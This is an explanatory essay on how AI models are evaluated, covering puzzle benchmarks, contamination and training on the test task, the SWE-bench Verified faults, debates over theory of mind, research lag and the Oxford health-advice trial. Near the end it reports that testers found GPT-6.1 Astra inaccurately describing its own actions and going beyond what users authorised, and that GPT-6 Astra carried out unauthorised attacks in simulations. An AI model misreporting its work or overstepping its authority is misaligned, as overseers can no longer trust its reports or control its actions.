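### The "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple extended the argument to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested the models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models made the early moves correctly but became much worse beyond about eight disks.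 They also wrote less reasoning on puzzles they could not solve.

Critics replied that the test measured how well models could write out a very long list without a mistake. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would have about a 77 per cent chance of a perfect solution with eight disks, 36 per cent with ten and practically zero with fifteen, even though it is equally good at every move.

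*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of how one error can spoil a solution. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then tried to put a large disk on a smaller one. It kept making illegal moves, and its output declared the puzzle finished at move 63, although the puzzle takes 127 moves.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several leading models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves, and they did very well. This was a preliminary test, and the models could have written the program from memory, since the standard version is in many textbooks. Still, the test shows that they could state a correct method for a puzzle whose moves they could not list in full. Whether that counts as solving the puzzle depends on whether one wants to measure finding a method or carrying it out.

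Shojaee and colleagues answered the second point well. They gave models the method and asked them only to follow it, and they still failed at about the same size of puzzle. The same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers, which takes fewer moves.

The argument over River Crossing was about whether the puzzles could be solved. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there. The original test included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues then limited their analysis to smaller versions, and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. In the invented example above, a model would make 11 moves without a mistake 99 per cent of the time, so the length of the answer cannot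 explain this failure.

All these results come from models released by mid-2025. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5, released that August, wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one of their elevator tasks, which is longer than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. This refutes the general claim that reasoning models cannot carry out long sequences of steps correctly. It does not show how often GPT-5 would succeed with ten disks, because the plan is the longest in their study and comes from a different puzzle.

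### Newer models that did no better

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks overall than Gemini 3 Pro, but it solved 31 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks with disguised names, compared with 39 for the older model. This could be a real decline or chance. Each model attempted each task only once, and with eight kinds of puzzle, one may well show a drop this large by chance. Gemini 3 Pro also solved more Blocksworld tasks with disguised names than with plain ones, 39 against 35, which suggests that scores on 45 tasks can easily vary by a few points.

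Whether a newer model does better can also depend on the prompt. In their 2024 retest, Valmeekam and colleagues gave models the 600 plain Blocksworld problems both with and without a solved example. With the example, GPT-4 solved 206 and its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 138. Without it, GPT-4 solved 210 and GPT-4 Turbo solved 241. Testing with only one of the prompts would therefore have shown either a large decline or an improvement, depending on which was used.

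Despite these exceptions, planning failures may have disappeared unusually fast because plans are easy to check. A program can quickly check whether a plan works, and developers can reward a model for each plan that does. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning. If easy checking is the reason, failures on tasks that need human judgement should last longer, but none of these studies tested that.

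### How the choice of retests affects the record

Bowman's criticism of tests built from one model's mistakes implies that a newer model can score higher on a retest without being more capable. Ullman's eight stories became well known because GPT-3.5 failed them, so any different model was likely to do somewhat better. The new stories by de Haan and colleagues and PlanBench's 600 problems are fairer tests because nobody chose them on the grounds that an earlier model had failed them.

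Researchers also choose which failures to retest and which results to publish, so published retests alone can't show what share of failures newer models have overcome. Suppose newer models have overcome 50 of 100 published failures. If researchers publish retests of 40 of those 50 and of 10 of the 50 that persist, 80 per cent of the published retests will describe a failure that has disappeared. If they instead publish retests of 10 that were overcome and 40 that persist, the figure will be 20 per cent.

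The choice of model has a similar effect. A writer could cite the 41 open-weight models to show that models still fail false-belief tests, or GPT-5's result on the story about Alice's violin to show that they now pass. Both results are correct, but they concern different models, and the violin story doesn't include cases where the character is right.

The retest of 50 widely cited behaviours is less susceptible to this problem because its results also include the behaviours that persisted. Nearly half of the 50 had mostly disappeared, but the proportion may be lower among reported failures in general, since developers are more likely to know about a widely cited failure and try to fix it.

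## Do newer models pass because they have trained on the tests?

When a model's failure becomes well known, its developer has a reason to fix it, but the fix may cover only that failure. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman call this "training away" a test. They imagine a program that multiplies by looking up each answer in a table. Whenever it gets a problem wrong, someone adds the right answer to the table, so its score keeps rising even though it never learns to multiply. They worry most about models that companies run on their own servers, because a company can train such a model on the questions researchers send it. They recommend testing downloadable models, whose parameters stay fixed.

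A newer model may pass a test that older models failed because the test items or their answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Or the developer may have trained it on that kind of task without showing it the items, which is known as training on the test task. Or the model may have become more capable in general. All three raise the score on the original test, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart.

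| Why the failure disappeared | New items of the same kind | Same ability in a different kind of task | Similar failures that nobody has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Mostly still fails | Still fails | Still fails |
| Training on the test task | Passes | Mostly still fails | Passes if the kind of task is the same |
| Training away | Passes if the fix was broad | Mostly still fails | Mostly still fails |
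| Greater general ability | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last column suggests an experiment. Suppose a researcher finds ten similar weaknesses in a model, publishes five and keeps the other five secret. If the next model has overcome four of the published weaknesses and none of the secret ones, the developer probably trained on the published ones. If it has overcome four of each, publication made no difference.

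Real cases are less clear-cut than the table, partly because training data can contaminate a test without repeating it word for word. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that would teach a model to solve a test problem despite different wording. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming competitions. Developers normally use filters that look for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these items.

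Some of this overlap is unintentional. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. But even unintentional overlap can raise scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories, its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by just as much on the half it had not seen. It did not improve on a related benchmark, but its accuracy there was close to chance, so a small gain might not have shown. When reworded problems made up only four in every 10,000 training examples, about the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

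New items, including the false-belief stories by de Haan and colleagues, are therefore weaker evidence of general ability than they seem. But GPT-5 still scored zero on their new version of Ullman's story about the cat on top of the containers, which was published two and a half years before the model came out, so if developers tried to train this failure away, they did not succeed.

### Giving every model the same training

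*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much of newer models' advantage came from training on the test task. It tested 56 base models, dating from March 2021 to June 2024, which had been pretrained but had not had the later training that produces a chatbot. It compared models from before and after November 2023 because developers' reports began around then to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer examples into the pretraining data.

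A newer model may score higher just because its developer used more computing power, so the comparison has to allow for that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the computing power used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text in the training data. On this estimate, Llama 3 8B used nearly as much as Llama 2 70B, a much larger model that trained on far less text. They then fitted the formula

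$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is computing power, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c*ₑ is the point where models start to do better than guessing. The slope α measures the benefit of more computing power, and ε is random error. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

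Next, they gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The models trained on about 100,000 questions for the multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly from other benchmarks' training sets, and on about 600,000 worked problems for mathematics. The table gives the newer models' lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Lead before the shared training | Lead after it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
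| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The lead disappeared on MMLU and GSM8K, the study's two main benchmarks, but remained statistically significant on MMLU Pro and MATH. The extra training may have suited the latter two less well, since MMLU Pro questions have ten possible answers and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four answers per question, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. They found much the same pattern on MMLU and GSM8K with 36 chat models.

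Another experiment helps to separate training on the test task from contamination. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had almost no lead over older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as A, B, C and D and asked for a letter, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers would not easily explain a lead that appears only when the format changes, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice questions.

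Newer models can still be better. The comparison is at equal computing power, and models with more of it still scored higher after the shared training. People who use a model without training it further also benefit from whatever training it has had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training for the tests as cheating, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up. Some developers now openly choose training data with the tests in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10 per cent of the text.

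The result also supports Bowman's warning about underclaiming. Some older models scored at chance before the shared training and well above it afterward, so their original scores may have understated what they could already do. But training on 600,000 worked problems can also teach new abilities, and the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from them.

All 56 models came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) have since extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They found that rankings agree better across benchmarks when every model gets the same preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) is the closest test on reasoning models. Wang and Heckel gave the same two-step preparation to small mathematical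 models and to versions of them that other teams had trained to reason. Each model first practised on one problem with a known answer. It then answered each benchmark question 32 times and received a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer, so it never saw the benchmark's correct answers.

Before this preparation, the reasoning versions of one model scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model. In a separate check, the models did about equally well on questions held back from the practice, which suggests that practising on the test questions did not spoil the result.

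The experiment may exaggerate the change. The scores from before the preparation came from other teams' papers, which may have used different test settings. Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could hold back a model trained to reason at length. The largest models in the main comparison had about seven billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to GPT-5 or its successors. Outside researchers generally cannot retrain the best commercial models in this way.

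### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is easier to demonstrate in commercial models, because a model sometimes reproduces text it has memorized. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, is a set of 500 real software problems from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

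OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February. Software engineers had checked 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common fault was that the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description did not include that name, so a model that solved the problem using a different name failed.

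The faulty problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the full set. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and progress may have looked slow because little was left to gain. Like other sets of questions that a model failed, the 138 probably contained a higher proportion of faulty ones than the rest of the benchmark.

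A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that this setting was probably added around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was fixing. It had apparently learned this from later versions of the code or from notes about them.

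OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and fix when given only its ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not the number of problems each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect of memory from the scores. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

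OpenAI recommended replacing it with a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

A model that failed every broken task could not have scored much above 70 per cent, so the best models must have passed some of them. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but human reviewers chose this as the main fault in only 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, too few to explain a score of 80.3 per cent. Unless the reviewers were too strict, models must sometimes have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

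### Problems with no published answer

Testers can reduce the risk of contamination by using material newer than the model's training data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a hacking test from software vulnerabilities from the previous three months, because the model might have trained on older ones. Using problems whose answers nobody has published is even safer.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from theoretical physicists. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer would not help. Each model worked alone, with software tools and no hints, and had to produce an exact answer.

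| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

One problem adapts a published calculation about a kind of black hole from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas and got the wrong answer, as one would expect from copying. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got it right. Memory still helped them, because many of the problems need formulas from the literature and both models solved 46 without being able to look any up. They had memorised much of the physics but could not have memorised the answers.

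Chandra and colleagues cannot fully rule out leaks, because some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions. They also ran each model only once. With 50 problems, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 89 per cent. Developers may well have trained these models on other physics problems with checkable answers, so the result does not rule out training on the test task. But if that training enables a model to solve new research problems in 11 areas of physics, its effect is not narrow.

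The result is also a poor measure of recent progress. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* reports that the best score on CritPt, another set of research-level physics problems, was 30.6 per cent in May 2026. The two results came from different models, problems and tools, and the answer keys may also have differed in quality. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

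AI agents have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Chandra and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which is to determine whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution showing that they can, with a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step. The problem had been open until then, so there was no published solution to memorise.

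The proof refutes the claim that language models can only repeat answers from their training data. Chandra and colleagues report that, for some other open problems, the people who prompted the agents had no formal expertise in mathematics, so these people probably did not supply the key ideas.

A model searching for a proof also needs to succeed only once. Suppose it finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, and a computer can check each attempt. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of having at least one correct proof is over 99 per cent. Someone who asks the same model once, with no way to check the answer, will get a wrong proof 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a great discovery is weak evidence of how reliably a model handles ordinary questions.

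The physics problems come closer to ordinary use because each model had one attempt, but one of Claude Opus 5.5's mistakes resembles the errors in Ullman's stories. The problem specified certain starting conditions, but with web access the model used different ones from a related paper. It did not make this mistake without the web. A familiar version of the problem had overridden what the question said, much as the "chocolate" label overrode the transparent bag. Neither the physics test nor the proof included reworded versions of the same problem, so they don't show how often this happens.

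### Matching answers and matching the process

Even if testers ruled out every kind of exposure and a model still passed a wide range of false-belief stories, people could disagree about whether it has theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman trace much of the dispute to two meanings of the term. Some researchers mean that a model reaches the same conclusions as people about what others believe, while others mean that it does so through the same kind of computation. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly compare answers, and those who deny it mostly use altered stories to argue that the computation is different, so both can be right.

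Hu, Sosa and Ullman think researchers should study the computation. They give the example of the mirror test, in which a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, psychologists conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test could still be a good one for children.

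The philosopher Ned Block made a more general argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour and storing them all in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and replies with the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. For an hour, no judge could tell it from a person. But it would only be repeating what its programmers had written, and Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. If Block is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

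The strongest reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a judge can choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the machine needs 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, stored conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), argues that any machine of a feasible size that reliably passes must therefore have a general way of producing sensible answers. On this view, behaviour is very good evidence of intelligence, though not the same thing. Block had anticipated the objection about size. Block's argument was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

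Shieber's reply works better for long, open conversations than for benchmarks. A model can pass the classic false-belief stories without a vast table, by always answering as if the character is mistaken. Someone who judges by behaviour therefore has as much reason as Ullman to want stories in which the character is right.

Judging a model by its process is also difficult, because psychologists do not agree on how people work out what others believe. People may reason from a theory of how beliefs lead to actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or respond directly to what they see. They also recall some answers from memory, as most adults do with 7 × 8. A model could use a different process from ours and still be good at understanding people.

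The process still matters in practice because knowing it helps predict what a model will do in cases nobody has tested. A program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table will fail on the first pair of numbers the table lacks. That is a difference in behaviour, so a wide enough test would find it. It is harder to say whether two systems that would give the same answers to every possible story could differ in whether they have theory of mind. Block's argument implies that they could, in which case no test score would reveal which of them had it.

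## Can one model be assessed before it is replaced?

Developers often replace a model before researchers can publish a careful assessment of it. Two audits from 2026 measured how far published research lags behind the available models.

### The distance from the best models

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for papers about language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 they found, 18,574 tested at least one named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or education. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the best model in the paper with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using the ECI, the scale that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

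The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the 10.45-point gap between them and the models in published tests is roughly ten months of progress. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95 per cent interval 3.75 to 4.45), which means the models in published tests improved about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

The size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4 per cent of those state when the test took place. For the rest, they assumed a date 180 days before publication. An earlier test date makes the gap smaller, because the best model at that time was weaker. The median gap would be 14.84 points if every undated test had taken place on the day of publication, and 3.83 points if every one had taken place a year before.

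For the 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model with an ECI score, no guess about the date was needed. Their median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. The gap may be smaller because researchers who record their test dates also take more care over which model they use. Or most teams may run their tests about a year before publication, in which case the 180-day assumption makes the undated papers look worse than they were. The audit cannot separate these explanations. But the tested models were usually behind, since the median gap was above zero in every field and under every assumption about dates.

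Vague model names add to the uncertainty. The audit lists GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best one tested in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, but only 207 of those papers explicitly name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others just say "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead chose the most likely version for each paper's date, the median gap across the whole audit fell to 9.01 points.

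Their estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general also has a margin of error, from 47.3 to 57.9 per cent. The language model that read the abstracts missed about a quarter of these conclusions, so they corrected its count using 231 papers that they had coded themselves. The estimate also depends on what coders judge to be a general conclusion, as one coder's labels would have given 50.2 per cent and the other's 58.6. The trend is clearer, with the odds that an abstract makes a general claim rising by about 23 per cent a year. Conclusions were therefore becoming broader while the tested models fell further behind.

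Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that researchers who report failures choose weaker models than those who report successes. After adjusting for field and year, papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A check of two related subject areas suggested that the audit's search found only about 60 per cent of the relevant papers, although the missing ones did not seem to use newer models. More importantly, Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so the size of the gap does not show how many results would differ for the newest models.

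### Why medical trials test old models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the delay in time rather than ability. They collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, a database of medical research. For the 5,775 records whose title or abstract named a model they could date, they counted the quarters between the newest named model's release and the paper's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in spring 2026.

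Part of this rise would have happened even if researchers had not changed which models they study. Suppose that half of all papers study model A, which never gets another release, and half study model B, which gets a new one every quarter. Two years later, papers on A have a lag of eight quarters and papers on B still have none, so the mean lag has risen from zero to four quarters. If researchers have meanwhile moved towards B, so that only 25% of papers still study A, the mean lag has risen to two quarters instead of four.

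Bin Tareaf and colleagues made the same comparison with real data. They held each model family's share of papers at its 2023 level and let only the age of the models change. The mean lag would then have grown by 0.753 quarters every quarter, reaching 10.92 quarters by the spring of 2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters every quarter. Researchers' move to newer models therefore cancelled about 56 per cent of the expected growth (1 − 0.329/0.753), with an interval from 50 to 65 per cent, but did not stop the lag from growing.

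The most rigorous studies were among the most out of date. Only 84 of the records were randomised controlled trials, which assign people to different treatments by chance. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute trials' lag behind current models more to the choice of model than to the time it takes to recruit and follow participants and go through peer review. Among the trials in which they could identify a model, 62 per cent had tested a family with no new release since the end of 2023, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. GPT-3.5 and unspecified versions of ChatGPT accounted for much of this. For families still getting releases, trials were no further behind than other studies. The difference was 0.02 quarters, with an interval from half a quarter less behind to half a quarter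 further behind.

The data from Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not fully separate the choice of an older model from the delay before publication. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in January 2023 was using the model then available in ChatGPT. If its trial came out in 2025, it would count as a study of a discontinued family, but only because of the delay. The method also treats any study of GPT-4 as using the newest GPT-4 release available when the paper came out. A slow trial of an early GPT-4 could therefore look up to date, and 11 of the 22 trials in the comparison of current families named GPT-4. The researchers acknowledge that 22 trials are too few to rule out an effect of slow research.

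The dated papers in the other audit allow a rough comparison between the effects of model choice and publication delay. The median paper used a model that was already 3.52 points behind the frontier at the time of the test, a gap that publication delay cannot explain. If a paper then takes another year to appear, the frontier advances by about 12.5 points. For a team that starts with a fairly recent model, the delay probably adds more to the gap than the original choice of model.

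### The dispute over the Oxford study

The Oxford study of AI health advice started with recent models. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) collected data between 21 August and 14 October 2024. One of their three models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. GPT-4o was about three months old when the trial began and five months old when data collection ended. It was almost 21 months old when *Nature Medicine* published the results on 9 February 2026, which matches the median trial in the medical audit.

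The team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine or a health website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

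| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| GPT-4o as the patient, using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people who used a model. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

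The conversations show where the models' knowledge failed to reach participants' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants then had to choose among an average of 2.21 suggestions, about a third of which were correct. Many left the relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it.

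The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, gives the example of two participants who had the same scenario, with a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache" and got a suggestion to rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and got advice to go to the emergency room. A sudden start is an important warning sign, and a doctor would probably have asked the first participant about it.

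According to Axios, *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose objected that the study covered only three particular models. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and far fewer people have heard of Command R+ than Claude or Gemini. The study's abstract names all three models, but the University of Oxford announced the study under the title *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), which sounds like a claim about chatbots in general.

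Roose is right that GPT-4o's scores cannot be used in place of GPT-5.2's. OpenAI made a similar point and gave a reason to expect better results from its current models, which it said were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If so, they may get more of the information that participants left out. But the figure comes from OpenAI's own data, and the models may still not ask often enough. Asking more questions also wouldn't necessarily help people choose among the model's suggestions.

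Some of the problems remain in newer models. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases reconstructed from medical conversations. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5 per cent of the time, even with instructions designed to help. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of the emergency cases, the service failed to send the patient to an emergency department.

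Some of these failures may result from how researchers ask the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues this from tests of newer general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could not retest ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. None of these tests involved members of the public talking to the models, so they cannot show whether people now get better advice than the Oxford participants did.

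Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether people using them would do any better. Their results support that caution, because the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. Tests with simulated patients also predicted people's results poorly. Retesting a new model without human participants is quick, but it would miss the main problem the study found.

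Repeating the study with people need not be slow either. Data collection took less than eight weeks, and paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900. The scenarios and the doctors' answers already exist. Most of the delay came after data collection, with almost 16 months between the last conversation and publication in the journal. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025), an article in the British Medical Association's magazine, reported the results before that, in July 2025.

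Some critics think journals are too slow for this work. The physician Vinay Prasad dismissed a June 2026 paper on medical AI as "already obsolete" because its last tests dated from that February. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist quoted by Axios, says new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

In the same article, the law professor Julia Powles defends peer-reviewed studies. She argues that without them, only the companies that build AI systems would check them. The Oxford dispute supports her argument, because the main evidence that newer models do better came from OpenAI's unpublished data. Finlayson also notes that companies build new models in response to observed problems. If a developer fixes a fault because a study found it, the study goes out of date partly because it was useful. Peer review also doesn't have to delay publication, since researchers can post a preprint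 as soon as they have results and let the journal check it later.

### Decisions that cannot wait

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how that version behaves with the settings and tools customers will use. It cannot rely on results from the previous model or wait for a journal to publish new ones. But it can start testing earlier than outside researchers can. If testing takes one month and begins two months before the planned launch, the company has its results a month before the launch date.

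OpenAI used such tests in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's testers saw more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests, the model inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

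Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was also more likely to keep working when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions. A single score for overall ability could have risen while the model became less safe to use.

Safety does not reliably improve from one version to the next, so a trend across earlier models would not have replaced these tests. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute had already found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

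Tests of GPT-6.1 cannot show whether a later version is safe, so OpenAI has to test each new version separately. But the GPT-6.1 tests were still useful because they informed the decision about its release. An assessment for a release decision has to be ready before launch, but it doesn't have to remain useful for years, as a paper on health advice does.

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's decision because they do not have the model. The press reports do not identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse or give the size of the differences. Powles's concern about internal checks applies here too, even though the company decided against a release.

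Rare failures are especially hard to assess before a launch. Suppose a company watches a model complete 1,000 varied tasks and it never exceeds its authority. A model that did so on 0.3 per cent of tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures in the test (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The company can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, which could mean up to 3,000 failures a day if the model handles a million similar tasks daily. To lower that limit to 0.03 per cent, the company would need to see about 10,000 tasks without a failure.

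Developers do not necessarily repeat every test for every update. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, for example, required a full new assessment of dangerous capabilities when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. The policy defined this as an improvement equivalent to using four times as much effective computing power. It also required a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in training and elicitation had built up. Such a rule suits dangers that grow with ability, but it could miss a change in behaviour, such as a greater tendency to act without permission. Companies therefore need to repeat tests of behaviour even when ability has barely changed.

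Tests for dangerous abilities also stop being useful once models pass them. If a model fails simple hacking exercises even after skilled testers have tried hard to get the best out of it, it is unlikely to be able to break into a well-defended network. If it passes, it might or might not be able to, so a test that could rule out the danger for an older model can't settle the question for a newer one that passes.

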